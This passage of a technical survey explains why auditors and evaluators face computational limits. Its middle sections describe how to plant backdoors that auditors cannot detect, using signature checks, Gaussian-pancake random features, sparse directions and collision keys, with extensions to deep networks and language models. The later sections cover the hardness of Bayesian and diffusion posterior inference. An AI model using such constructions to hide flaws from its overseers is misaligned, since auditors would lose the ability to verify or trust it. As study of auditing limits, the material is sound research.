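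Functions that are hard on average exist, because a randomly chosen function is almost certainly one. Let g assign a random bit to each of the 2⁵⁰ strings of 50 bits. Any program written without knowledge of g will match it on very nearly half of them. Some programs will do better by luck, but there are few enough programs of up to a gigabyte that, by a standard bound on random fluctuations, almost certainly none of them is right on more than 50.2% of the strings, however long it runs. A table of all the values of g is right on every string, but it takes up about 141 terabytes.

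This example has two fixed budgets and doesn't involve polynomial time. The argument works for any two budgets that such a function separates, as long as the smaller one leaves room for the encoding step. In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, an earlier version of this part of the work, Nakkiran (2019) points out that functions requiring exponential time are unlikely to appear in nature. He suggests a more realistic case, a function that is hard on average for neural networks of a particular size. A larger network could then be robust where every network of that size fails, regardless of the data used to train the smaller networks.

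Nakkiran calls the first bit in these tasks an "easy but fragile" feature. He shows that such a feature need not stand out, so an evaluator may not notice it and know to distrust it. His construction spreads the label over many pairs of numbers between 0 and 1. Each number on its own is uniformly distributed, but the two numbers in a pair are equal if the label is 0 and differ by a small fixed amount if it is 1. An attacker can erase all the differences by shifting every number by half that amount. Random noise of the same size almost never does this, since it would have to shrink the difference in every pair. A simple classifier that compares the numbers in each pair is therefore accurate on clean and noisy inputs but fails against an attacker.

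With a random g, whoever prepares the examples needs the 141-terabyte table too. Degwekar and colleagues avoid this by having the designer start from the answer. The designer picks a random x, computes f(x) with a one-way function f that never gives two inputs the same output, and pairs the result with one bit of information about x. In the small RSA example with the modulus 8051, the public key turns 3557 into 2 with three multiplications. Since 3557 is odd, the designer can put (2, 1) in class 0 and (2, 0) in class 1. An evaluator that sees only (2, 1) must recover 3557 from 2 to know whether the 1 is correct. The RSA private key makes that easy, so a task with no fast robust classifier needs a function that has no such key.

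## Can an auditor tell a sound model from one with a planted flaw?

An evaluator that receives a classifier trained by a stronger party must either trust that party or check the model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, ask how much such a check can achieve. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The company plants a *backdoor*, a hidden way to change the classifier's output, and then sells applicants advice on which digits of the requested amount to change to get approved.

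The bank can easily check the classifier's accuracy. It holds back 10,000 past applications that the company has never seen and counts the classifier's mistakes on them. At least 95% of the time, the measured error rate is within one percentage point of the true one, regardless of the model's size or the company's honesty. But the test misses the backdoor, because hardly any ordinary application contains the alteration that triggers it.

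### What makes a backdoor undetectable

The definition starts from an honest training algorithm, Train, which takes labelled examples and returns a classifier with outputs +1 and −1. A backdoor for Train is a pair of efficient algorithms:

- *Backdoor* takes the place of Train and returns a classifier h̃ together with a secret key;
- *Activate* takes an input x and the key, and returns an input x′ within a fixed distance γ of x for which h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

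If h̃ classifies x correctly, x′ is an adversarial example. Ordinary models have adversarial examples too, but the key-holder can produce one on demand for any input the backdoor covers.

The backdoor is *undetectable* if no efficient auditor has more than a negligible advantage in distinguishing the classifiers that Backdoor returns from those that Train returns. The auditor receives one model and must decide which algorithm produced it, without an honestly trained copy for comparison. An auditor with *black-box* access can only submit inputs and see the outputs, while one with *white-box* access receives the model's full description, including its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a weaker version in which the auditor sees only averages over the data, such as the error rate.

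Measuring accuracy is itself an efficient test, so a model with an undetectable backdoor must be about as accurate as an honest one.

### Finding the difference means forging a signature

If one-way functions exist, every training algorithm has a backdoor that is black-box undetectable. In a simplified version, someone divides the input's coordinates into 100 groups and picks a secret 100-bit string. The altered model checks whether the number of positive coordinates in each group is odd or even, and compares the 100 results with the string. If they all match, it outputs the answer encoded in one designated coordinate. Otherwise it answers as the original model would.

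For any given input, the chance of a match is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so an auditor who only submits inputs will practically never see one. The key-holder can make any input match by changing the sign of at most one coordinate per group. However, anyone who reads the model finds the secret string and can then use the backdoor too.

The full construction therefore replaces the string with a digital signature. The altered model treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature on it, which it checks with a built-in public key. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer specified in the message. Otherwise it answers as before. The backdoor key is the private signing key. With n-bit signatures, the key-holder changes at most n + 1 input coordinates.

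The altered model and the original differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so anyone who finds such an input without the private key has forged a signature. This gives a *reduction*, a proof that a successful auditor could be used to solve a problem believed to be infeasible. Suppose an efficient auditor can tell the two models apart with an advantage of 1%. A forger who knows only the public key can build the altered model, run the auditor on it and check every query for a valid signature. Both models give identical answers until the auditor submits one, so to gain its 1% advantage the auditor must submit a valid signature in at least 1% of runs, and the forger can copy it. If the signature scheme is secure, no such auditor exists.

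Reading the weights does not make it easier to find such an input, because the forger has the whole altered model as well. But an auditor who can read the weights may not need one, because the signature check is part of the model and Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide it in the general construction. They show that some lattice-based signature checks fit into a four-layer neural network, which might look fairly natural, but they do not prove that an auditor would overlook one.

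The proof needs a scheme in which no valid pair of message and signature is easy to find. The small RSA scheme with modulus 8051 and exponent 5 fails this requirement because an auditor can choose the signature 3 first and then compute the message it signs, 3⁵ = 243. Practical schemes prevent this by scrambling the message before signing it.

Garg and colleagues also put signatures into inputs, but they did so to protect the label from an attacker who could not forge a signature, whereas here the attacker holds the signing key.

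With the signature construction, collecting loan applications that used the backdoor would not help the bank make new ones. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property *non-replicability* and define it by comparing two attackers who lack the key. One receives the model and can ask for the altered version of any input, while the other receives only the model. The backdoor is non-replicable if this extra help gives at most a negligible improvement in the chance of producing a new pair of nearby inputs with different outputs. The comparison is needed because the model may have ordinary adversarial examples that anyone could find. The new pair also can't include an altered input the attacker was given, since almost any neighbour of that input would complete a pair.

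The proof of this property shows that the attacker without help can simulate the help. This attacker replaces the public key in the model with one whose private key it knows, runs the other attacker on the result, and signs whatever that attacker requests. The pair that the other attacker produces cannot depend on a new signature, since that would be a forgery, so it must exploit an ordinary weakness that the original model also has.

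If Train produces classifiers with no adversarial examples, a model with this backdoor has an adversarial example near every input, and nobody without the key can efficiently find one.

### A backdoor in the random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove white-box undetectability, but only for particular training methods. Their main case is *random Fourier features*, a method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. The classifier is

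h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) ).

Here ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the inner product of the input x with a random vector gᵢ, and bᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. An honest trainer draws each gᵢ from a standard normal distribution in d dimensions. The gᵢ and bᵢ then stay fixed, and training adjusts only the weights wᵢ, using any method for linear classifiers.

A dishonest trainer first picks a secret vector s, the key, and then draws each gᵢ so that ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ is very close to a half-integer such as 7.5 or −2.5. Adding s to an input shifts every cosine by a whole number of turns plus a half, which reverses its sign. For example, if ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ is 3.1, the cosine is 0.81. Adding 7.5 gives 10.6, and the cosine becomes −0.81. Since every term changes sign, the sum does too, and the classifier gives the opposite label. The theorem assumes that the sum is never extremely close to zero, where the small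 deviations from half-integers might affect the label.

In 10,000 dimensions, one choice of parameters gives a key s that changes 100 coordinates and has length 20. For honest vectors, ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 20, so its fractional part is almost uniform. The dishonest vectors lie in thin parallel layers, hence the name *Gaussian pancakes*. Anyone who knows s can see the layers at once. Anyone else has to find a hidden direction in data that look normally distributed in every other direction, which is the same kind of problem as the hidden-subspace task. The layers are also blurred by about the amount that Zadik and colleagues say is enough to defeat their lattice method.

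Joan Bruna, Oded Regev and two co-authors proved in 2021 that this problem is at least as hard as some standard lattice problems. Their result also supports a conjecture by Bubeck and colleagues that no efficient algorithm can solve the hidden-subspace task. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the task's hardness follows from the same assumption.

The theorem assumes that at least one of two lattice problems has no efficient quantum algorithm. The first is to estimate the length of a lattice's shortest vector, and the second is to find a full set of short independent vectors, both to within a polynomial factor. That problem only needs to be hard on some lattices, because an efficient auditor that recognised typical pancakes would give an efficient quantum algorithm for every lattice. Factoring has no comparable guarantee that typical instances are as hard as the worst ones. A quantum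 attack, such as the one Anthropic published in November 2026, would refute the assumption only if it led to efficient algorithms for both problems on every lattice.

Given a batch of vectors of unknown origin, anyone can use them as the gᵢ and complete the training as usual. The resulting model has the backdoor if the vectors are pancakes and is honest otherwise. An auditor who could tell the two models apart could therefore tell the two kinds of vectors apart.

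The dishonest company changes only the random numbers used in training. It can run the prescribed algorithm on the bank's own data, then hand over the data, the weights and the random draws without revealing the backdoor. Even a proof that the training ran exactly as specified doesn't protect the bank unless it also covers where the random numbers came from.

This backdoor is easy to replicate. Activating it always adds the same vector s to the input, so anyone who sees an input before and after activation can subtract one from the other to get the key. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a natural training method can have a backdoor that is both non-replicable and white-box undetectable.

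### Why robustness is harder to certify than accuracy

Suppose a training method always returns perfectly robust classifiers, and an attacker can plant undetectable backdoors in them. Every input to a backdoored model then has an adversarial example, yet no efficient auditor can distinguish the model from a robust one. If an efficient certification procedure approves 99% of the robust models, it also approves 99% of the backdoored ones, up to a negligible difference. A procedure that never approves a non-robust model must therefore reject almost all the robust ones too.

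The signature construction provides such a backdoor for every training method, as long as the certifier can only submit inputs. Testing alone therefore cannot certify robustness when the trainer is dishonest, at least for alterations large enough to hold a signature. Testing can still estimate accuracy from a sample, because accuracy is an average. But robustness requires that no harmful alteration exists near an input, and a billion random alterations will not include a valid signature.

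For a certifier who reads the weights, the conclusion depends on the type of model. The distance from an input to the boundary of a linear classifier is |⟨w, x⟩ + b| / ‖w‖, which is quick to compute, so nobody can hide a nearby adversarial example in one. More generally, a training method cannot have a white-box undetectable backdoor if an efficient procedure can certify the models the method usually returns and never certifies a fragile one. Goldwasser and colleagues write that their argument applies to any robust training method anyone may devise. With white-box access, it applies only to methods that have such a backdoor, and they prove that these backdoors exist for two kinds of network with a single hidden layer.

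### Deeper and pre-trained networks

Their other white-box construction is for networks of *ReLU* units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. It makes the first-layer weights slightly more variable along a secret direction with few non-zero coordinates. Detecting such a direction is a known problem called *sparse PCA*. With 100 non-zero coordinates out of 10,000, there are roughly 10²⁴² possible sets of coordinates, and computer scientists believe that no efficient method works if the extra variability is small enough. The guarantee is weaker than in the lattice case because, as Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, the auditor's advantage tends to zero as the dimension grows but is not negligible in the cryptographic sense.

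Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to deep networks and language models in 2024. They used *indistinguishability obfuscation*, which rewrites programs so that, given two programs of equal length and identical behaviour, nobody can efficiently tell which one a rewritten version came from. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) describe this proof as far from practical and note that even its honest models must contain obfuscated circuits. The theorem therefore has little bearing on ordinary networks, since an auditor who knows that normal training never produces such circuits could reject any model that has them. Draguns and colleagues built a related backdoor for language models, also in 2024. No outsider can efficiently trigger it, even with the weights, but Eggen and colleagues report that it falls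 short of full white-box undetectability.

Two papers from May 2026 study image classifiers used in practice. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) modify classifiers that someone else has trained, adding a faint sparse signal to the weights and covering it with random noise. Because a trained model is one fixed set of weights, there is no distribution of honest models to compare the backdoored model with, so they compare it with the original weights plus the same kind of noise. If the original model classifies its inputs decisively enough, this noisy version gives the same labels and is equally harmless. Their theorem states that telling the backdoored version from the noisy one is at least as hard as sparse PCA.

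The theorem does not cover an auditor who checks whether anyone has added noise to the weights. Eggen and colleagues object that the noisy weights no longer follow a naturally occurring distribution. Choudhary and colleagues justify the comparison by requiring that an auditor never reject a model that does its job and has no planted trigger. That requirement is reasonable for a public repository that has to accept models from anyone, but a buyer who can insist on unmodified weights has no reason to accept the noise.

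Their tests cover three kinds of network on three image datasets. On CIFAR-10 the trigger worked more than 93% of the time. Three existing detection tools separated backdoored models from clean ones with an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, the backdoored models were 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the originals, and a few hundred labelled images are enough to reveal a loss of eight points. According to the theorem, the backdoored model should be nearly as accurate as the noisy version, which should match the original. It therefore seems that either the guarantee is loose at these sizes or its conditions hold only roughly.

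Any network that separates two classes must have internal directions that distinguish them, and the backdoor designed by Eggen and colleagues strengthens one of these instead of adding a new one. They show that detecting the change means deciding which of two unknown distributions the weights came from, and they conjecture, but do not prove, that this is infeasible in practice. They tested the backdoor on ResNet18, a widely used convolutional network, and on a Vision Transformer, using ordinary photographs and medical images. None of the five defences they tried disabled the backdoor without also making the model useless.

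These results show only that particular tools fail. Before 2022, backdoor research largely alternated between attacks that beat the current detectors and detectors that caught the current attacks. Goldwasser and colleagues proposed a formal definition to end this cycle, and a conjecture supported by the failure of five defences does not end it.

### Flaws that an unlimited search cannot trace to anyone

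An auditor with unlimited computation could defeat most of these backdoors by finding the secret direction or a valid signature. Bogdanov and colleagues construct one that survives even this. Their auditor reads every weight and can compute for as long as it likes. The network must satisfy three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by an m × n matrix of independent normal random numbers, with m much smaller than n, and training leaves this matrix unchanged.
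- The remaining layers are *bi-Lipschitz*, meaning that they neither stretch nor shrink the distance between two points by more than fixed factors.
- Inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

This flaw, unlike those above, is a *collision*, a pair of different inputs that the model maps to almost the same output. If a model compares images by their outputs, a collision makes it treat two different images as the same.

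The key z is a list of n signs, each +1 or −1. The trainer picks z at random, then draws each row of the matrix so that its entries, multiplied by these signs, sum to very nearly zero. To activate the backdoor, the key-holder adds z to the input. Every input number changes by one, but the first layer's output barely changes, and the later layers cannot magnify the difference much.

Finding such a list for a given matrix is hard even when the matrix has a single row, where the task is to put a plus or minus sign in front of each of n numbers so that they nearly cancel. For 1,000 numbers, the best choice of signs typically leaves a total of around 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The best known efficient method, due to Narendra Karmarkar and Richard Karp, gets to about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, up to a constant factor in the exponent. The trainer avoids the problem by choosing the signs before the numbers, much as an RSA key-holder chooses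 the primes before multiplying them.

An honest matrix also has lists of this kind. For small κ, each of the 2ⁿ lists of signs has a probability of about (0.8κ)^m of bringing all m totals within κ√n of zero. If κ is a few times 2^(−n/m), an honest matrix is expected to have many such lists, so an auditor who finds one by exhaustive search cannot conclude that someone planted it.

Planting multiplies each matrix's probability under an honest draw by a factor proportional to its number of suitable lists. If every matrix had the same number, the planted and honest distributions would be identical. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the number varies little between matrices, so the greatest advantage any test can have, however slow, is of order √(m/n), apart from a logarithmic factor. This greatest advantage is called the *total variation distance*. The backdoored model is otherwise trained normally,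 so the same limit applies to the finished network.

A simple test comes close to this limit. The auditor sums the squares of all the entries of the matrix. Because the trainer has fixed one total per row, this sum is on average about m lower than for a sound model. With a million inputs and a first layer of a thousand outputs, the sum for a sound model is about a billion, with a standard deviation of about 45,000. The shortfall is only 1,000, so the test has an advantage of less than one percentage point.

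This is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense, which allows the auditor any polynomial number of attempts. An auditor with 10,000 such models from the same trainer, each with its own key, could add up their sums, and the shortfall would then be more than two standard deviations.

### What the key is worth

An undetectable backdoor is only useful if the key lets its holder do something that outsiders cannot. Bogdanov and colleagues measure this by *backdoor strength*. The numerator is the smallest difference in output that an efficient outsider can achieve with two different inputs, and the denominator is the largest difference that remains when someone uses the key. The key gives an advantage if the ratio exceeds 1. They prove that it is at least about

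2^(n/m) / (β √(nm)),

where β measures how much the later layers distort distances. With a million inputs, a thousand first-layer outputs and little distortion, this is about 2⁹⁸⁵.

The proof assumes that lattice problems are hard, and it covers only efficient outsiders. A party with unlimited computation could search all the lists of signs and find z, or another list that works as well. It could then exploit the flaw as the key-holder can, but it still would not know whether anyone had planted it.

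By this measure, the random-feature backdoor from 2022 has a strength below 1. Bogdanov and colleagues report an observation by Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn that an outsider can efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples for those models than the key provides. The key therefore gives its holder no advantage, although the backdoor remains undetectable.

This also weakens the case against certification. An auditor can efficiently run the outsider's attack and check whether it succeeds. If it succeeded on backdoored models and failed on honest ones, the auditor could tell them apart, which the theorem rules out. Honest random-feature models must therefore be vulnerable to the same attack, so they are not an example of robust models that an auditor cannot distinguish from fragile ones. The signature construction avoids this objection because outsiders cannot find the planted examples, but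 an auditor may notice its signature check in the weights.

Bogdanov and his co-authors impose conditions that exclude most classifiers. A network that ends in ten outputs, one per category, has to compress its data again after the first layer, which the bi-Lipschitz condition forbids. For their demonstration they therefore trained an *embedding* model, which turns an image into a list of numbers so that similar images get similar lists. The images were 28 × 28 pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, and the first layer reduced 784 pixels to 256 numbers. A simple classifier using these embeddings was right about 89% of the time, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. In the embedding, an altered picture of an ankle boot was much closer to the original than a picture of another boot was.

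At this size the theorem guarantees almost nothing. The square root of m/n is 0.57, and the formula divides 2^(n/m), which is about 8, by 448.

Further experiments used matrices with 100 columns and between 10 and 30 rows. The planted lists gave results hundreds of millions of times smaller than any that three other search methods could find. A matrix of this size without a planted list would almost never have a list this good, so anyone who could search all 2¹⁰⁰ lists would know it was planted. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that these backdoors are stronger than their theorem allows. They think it is plausible that no efficient auditor could detect the backdoors, but leave the question open.

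### Hardness without a planted flaw

Random compressing matrices are often used to reduce the size of data because they approximately preserve the distances between points, a fact known as the *Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma*. In earlier work with Vinod Vaikuntanathan, Bogdanov and his co-authors found that collisions between whole-number inputs to such matrices are infeasible to find, again assuming that lattice problems are hard. Honestly trained networks that meet the three conditions therefore also contain collisions that no efficient party can find.

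Bogdanov and colleagues find this surprising because cryptographic functions normally depend on rigid arithmetic in finite number systems, and small design changes can make them insecure. Here the same kind of hardness appears in a component that engineers use for other reasons, and it remains when the later layers learn from noisy data.

They also suggest using the backdoor as proof of ownership. If the trainer reveals z, anyone can run the model on z and on a list of zeros and confirm that the two outputs are almost the same. No outsider could have found a list like z efficiently. The proof works only once unless the trainer adds further cryptography, because revealing z also gives away the key. A trainer who drew the matrix honestly has no comparable way to prove that they hold no key, because the weights look the same either way. They would have to show where the random numbers came from.

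## Why can the evaluator not simply compute the Bayesian answer?

In principle, an auditor who suspects a planted flaw can use Bayes' rule to decide whether it is there. For the ReLU backdoor, this means comparing how probable the model's weights are under an honest trainer and under a dishonest one. The probability under an honest trainer is a product of normal densities, which a computer can multiply quickly. Under a dishonest trainer, it is an average over every secret direction the trainer might have picked, and there are far too many to go through.

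The same cost appears in the general form of the rule. For a hypothesis h and evidence e,

P(h | e) = P(e | h) P(h) / Σ P(e | h′) P(h′).

The numerator involves one hypothesis and usually takes little computation. The denominator sums over every hypothesis h′, so it has two terms in the example with a fair and a two-headed coin.

### Counting the terms in a network

A *Bayesian network* is a compact way to write down a prior over many related facts. Each variable has a table of its probabilities given the values of a few other variables, called its parents. The probability of a complete set of values is the product of one entry from each table. Suppose a network has 100 yes-or-no variables with at most two parents each. Each table needs at most four numbers, so at most 400 numbers describe the whole prior. But once the evaluator observes one variable, the denominator in Bayes' rule is a sum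 of 2⁹⁹ terms, one for each combination of values of the other 99 variables. Adding them one at a time at a billion a second would take about 20 trillion years.

A sum with many terms can still be quick to compute. Suppose the 100 variables form a chain in which each depends only on the one before, and the evaluator observes the first and asks about the last. The first table gives the probabilities for the second variable. Two multiplications turn those into the probability that the third is "yes", and each later variable takes two more, so the total is fewer than 200.

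Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is *NP-hard*. An efficient algorithm for it would give an efficient algorithm for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, so P would equal NP. Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that this is because a network can encode a logical formula. For example, a network for "(a or b) and (b or c)" can treat a, b and c as fair coins, with a variable for each bracket that is "yes" exactly when the bracket is true, and a last variable that is "yes" exactly when both brackets are true. Five of the eight settings of a, b and c make the formula true, so the last variable is "yes" with probability 5/8. For a formula with any number of variables, this probability is above zero exactly when some setting satisfies the formula. Computing it would therefore solve the *satisfiability problem*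 of deciding whether such a setting exists, to which every problem with easily checked solutions reduces.

Cooper's theorem covers networks of any shape with any set of observed variables, with network size measured by the total size of the tables. *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* describes the worst-case time as exponential but adds that nobody has formally proved this. Shimony's 1994 paper *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* proves a similar result for finding the most probable set of values, even when the network's description grows only linearly with the number of variables.

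The difficulty goes beyond telling zero from a tiny positive number. Roth (1993), in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, reduces several kinds of probabilistic reasoning, including Bayesian networks, to counting the settings that satisfy a formula. Counting is intractable even for formulas without any "not", like the one above. Such a formula is always satisfiable, since setting every variable to "true" works, so only the count is hard. For most of the restricted kinds of formula he considers, even an approximate count is intractable.

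### Approximate answers

An evaluator rarely needs a very precise probability. In 1993, Paul Dagum and Michael Luby asked whether an approximate one is easier to compute, using two definitions that Huggins sets out. If the true posterior probability is p, an absolute approximation lies between p − ε and p + ε, and a relative approximation lies between p/(1 + ε) and p(1 + ε). Finding either is NP-hard. The absolute version is hard for every ε below ½ and trivial at ½, because the answer ½ is always within ½ of p. Randomised algorithms that are right with high probability can't find these approximations efficiently either, unless such algorithms can efficiently solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check, which few computer scientists believe.

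Allowing an error as large as 0.2 doesn't make the problem easier. Take a formula F whose n variables are fair coins, and toss one more fair coin, A. Let the evidence variable be "yes" if A is heads and F is true, or if A is tails and all n other coins are heads. If k settings of the variables satisfy F, the posterior probability that A was heads, given a "yes", is k/(k + 1). This is 0 if k is 0 and at least ½ otherwise, so a method that always came within 0.2 of the posterior would solve the satisfiability problem.

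An evaluator can usually estimate any unconditional probability to within a percentage point by running the network forwards 10,000 times and counting the runs in which the event occurs. To condition on evidence with this method, it has to discard every run that doesn't match the evidence, and in the construction above a match may occur only once in about 2ⁿ runs. Dagum and Chavez (1993), in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*, point out that it is NP-hard even to determine whether the number of runs needed is finite.

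*On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations* finds that several looser notions of approximate counting, which practitioners use hoping to save time, do not really reduce the computational complexity.

Cognitive scientists have argued about the same results, because many of them model human judgement as Bayesian inference. Their usual reply to the charge of intractability was that the mind only approximates the Bayesian answer. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij (2011), in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, object that approximation alone cannot make an intractable model tractable. For example, when looking for the most probable explanation of some observations, it is NP-hard to find one whose probability is close to the maximum, and also to find one whose probability is at least q, for any fixed q between 0 and 1. They accept that approximate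 algorithms often run fast and do well, but argue that this happens on a subset of inputs that is tractable for some other reason, which a modeller has to identify.

"Approximate" also has several meanings. *Bridging the gap between theory and practice of approximate Bayesian inference*, by Kwisthout and van Rooij, distinguishes between an explanation that is nearly as probable as the best one, one that resembles it, and one that is likely to be the best. None of these implies the others. For example, a diagnosis that is almost as probable as the best one can name a different disease.

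Sampling aims at the third meaning. The evaluator draws random values for the variables it doesn't know, finds the best explanation for each draw and takes a majority vote. If 80% of draws give the same explanation, 25 draws identify the right winner more than 99.9% of the time. If two explanations split the draws 50.1% to 49.9%, the evaluator needs about 680,000 draws to be right 95% of the time. The margin can shrink exponentially as the number of unknown variables grows, and the number of draws needed then grows exponentially. At a more basic level, Levy (2025), in *Approximating Bayes?*, finds problems with three readings of the claim that the mind approximates one computation by executing another.

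### A posterior that is hard on typical evidence

These theorems all concern the worst case, so they rule out an algorithm that is fast on every network but not one that is fast on nearly all the networks an evaluator will meet. *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (Gupta, Jalal and colleagues, 2024) proves a result about typical evidence, assuming that one-way functions exist.

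Let f be a one-way function, and let the prior be uniform over pairs (s, f(s)), where s is a string of random bits. Sampling from this prior is easy, since anyone can pick s at random and compute f(s). If the evaluator observes only f(s), the posterior is uniform over the strings that f maps to that value. An efficient algorithm that could sample from this posterior would, given z = f(s), find a string s′ with f(s′) = z. It would therefore invert f on typical outputs, which no efficient algorithm can do because f is one-way.

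For example, if s is a pair of large random primes and f(s) is their product, a sampler that returned the primes in either order would have factored the product.

The sampler's accuracy hardly matters, because any output consistent with the observation inverts f. Computing probabilities would be no easier. Suppose an evaluator could compute the posterior probability that each bit of s is 1, given the bits before it. It could then fix each bit in turn to a value with positive probability and recover a 128-bit s in 128 steps.

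The evaluator fails on almost all evidence drawn from the prior, even though nobody selected that evidence to be difficult. The evaluator also knows the prior exactly, so it has nothing to learn, whereas much of the difficulty in the earlier classification tasks came from learning from examples.

The argument also applies to Bayesian networks. A circuit of simple logic gates can compute f, and each gate can be represented as a yes-or-no variable with two parents. A network of modest size can therefore represent the pair (s, f(s)), so if one-way functions exist, inference in some networks is hard on typical evidence as well as in the worst case.

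### The same argument for diffusion models

A *diffusion model*, the kind used in image generators such as Stable Diffusion, learns to remove noise from data. For each noise level σ, it approximates the *smoothed score*, the gradient of log p_σ(x), where p_σ is the distribution of the data after adding Gaussian noise of that size. This gradient points in the direction that increases the probability of a noisy input fastest. To generate a sample, the model starts from pure noise and follows the scores through decreasing noise levels.

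Engineers also use such a model as a prior. In magnetic resonance imaging, for example, the scanner takes a limited number of noisy measurements y = Ax + η of an image x, where A is a known matrix with fewer rows than columns. The engineers want a sample from the posterior, that is, a plausible image that also fits the measurements.

Gupta et al. call a distribution *well-modelled* if a neural network of polynomial size accurately approximates its smoothed scores at every relevant noise level. Earlier work had proved that anyone can sample efficiently from a well-modelled prior. The plain (s, f(s)) prior might not be well-modelled, because many pairs contribute to the score at intermediate noise levels, and it's unclear whether a polynomial-size network could approximate it.

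They therefore encode f(s) differently. Each bit of s becomes a number close to +R or −R, for a fairly large R. Each bit of f(s) becomes a normally distributed number restricted to a comb of points spaced ε apart, and the bit determines whether the comb is shifted by ε/2. When the noise is much larger than ε, it blurs both combs into the same normal distribution, so the score no longer depends on f. When the noise is small, a network can read s from the signs of the first coordinates, compute f(s) and work out the score. These two noise ranges overlap, so together they cover every noise level.

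A measurement of the comb coordinates with noise well below ε still reveals f(s). Anyone with a posterior sampler can invert f at a value z by simulating such a measurement for z, running the sampler on it and reading the signs of the first coordinates of the sample.

The theorem states that if one-way functions exist, then for any m between d^0.01 and d/2 there is a well-modelled prior in d dimensions, and a set of m linear measurements with noise of order 1/log² d, for which posterior sampling takes superpolynomial time. The accuracy standard is lenient, since a sampler passes if, for 90% of measurements, its output can be paired with a true posterior sample so that the two lie within 0.1 of each other 90% of the time.

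*Rejection sampling* works under mild conditions, but it is slow. It draws x from the prior, accepts it with probability exp(−‖Ax − y‖² / 2β²), where β is the size of the measurement noise, and otherwise tries again. If about one draw in ten fits each measurement, only about one in ten billion fits ten independent measurements. In general, the number of draws needed grows like (C/β)^m, where m is the number of measurements and C is a constant.

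Gupta and colleagues prove that, if some one-way function takes exponential time to invert, no algorithm is much faster than rejection sampling in general. Their hard cases require time 2^(cm) for some constant c > 0, while rejection sampling takes about 2^(c′m log log d). The exponents differ only by a constant factor and log log d, which grows very slowly. For the plain (s, f(s)) prior, rejection sampling amounts to inverting f by guessing s until f(s) matches.

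Yet people use diffusion models for such reconstructions every day, with decent results. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that any theory of why it works must assume something about the data. The hard prior in their proof comes from cryptography, and the theorem doesn't imply that photographs or medical scans resemble it.

### Structure that makes inference fast

The chain of 100 variables was easy because its connections were local. *Treewidth* measures roughly how far a network's connections depart from those of a tree. Kwisthout and van Rooij give the time needed to find the most probable explanation as proportional to c^w × n, where n is the number of variables, c is the number of values each can take, and w is the treewidth. For 100 yes-or-no variables, the formula gives 800 steps at treewidth 3 and about 10¹⁷ at treewidth 50.

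Exact inference is still practical when a network has only a few loops. In *Probabilistic Inference in Multiply Connected Belief Networks Using Loop Cutsets*, Suermondt and Cooper study a method that fixes the values of enough variables to break every loop, then runs Judea Pearl's fast algorithm for loop-free networks. The method needs one run for each combination of the fixed values, so fixing ten yes-or-no variables requires 1,024 runs. Finding the best set of variables to fix is NP-hard, but they give a fast heuristic that finds a small one.

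Uncertainty can also make inference easier. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, note that their hardness result covers networks with conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. According to Huggins, they found a fast randomised algorithm for networks that meet a condition on the ratio between the highest and lowest probability of each value of a variable, across all settings of its parents. The largest of these ratios must grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the network. A medical test that is positive for 90% of patients with a disease and 5% of those without has a ratio of 18. The variables that encode a logical formula have an infinite ratio, because their parents determine their values and the lowest probability is therefore 0.

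The result requires a limit on the number of observations, which Huggins doesn't mention. If thirty independent observations each favour a hypothesis by only three to one, together they favour it by about 2 × 10¹⁴ to one, so enough mild evidence can approximate a logical gate.

In a *conjugate* model the posterior has the same form as the prior, so updating changes only a few numbers. The rule of halving every score comes from such a model, in which the prior and posterior for the true value are both normal. A mixture of normal distributions also stays a mixture, and its new centres and weights have exact formulas, but computing them takes little work only if the mixture has few components. *Posterior Sampling with Denoising Oracles via Tilted Transport* (Bruna and Han, 2024) discusses a mixture with one component at each corner of a d-dimensional cube, for which the posterior formula has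 2^d weights.

They use this prior for a second proof that posterior sampling is hard in general. The prior on the corners is just d independent coin flips with values +1 and −1, so all the difficulty comes from the measurements. Suppose the measurements give no information about at least one direction and determine the best-covered direction with noise of standard deviation σ. Their results give an efficient sampler if σ is above 1. If σ is below about 0.7, no efficient algorithm handles every such set of measurements unless NP = RP, the same unlikely condition that would make efficient randomised approximation possible. Between these values there is only weaker evidence of hardness. This is again a worst-case result, unlike that of Gupta and colleagues, but its prior is far less contrived.

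Bruna and Han conclude that a provable method has to restrict the measurements or use the structure of the prior. Precise measurements in every direction make the posterior single-peaked, and very noisy measurements barely change the prior, so both cases should be easy. If the measurement is a noisy copy of the whole input, running the diffusion model's usual denoising process from the measurement, starting at the matching noise level, gives an exact posterior sample.

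### What annealed Langevin sampling guarantees

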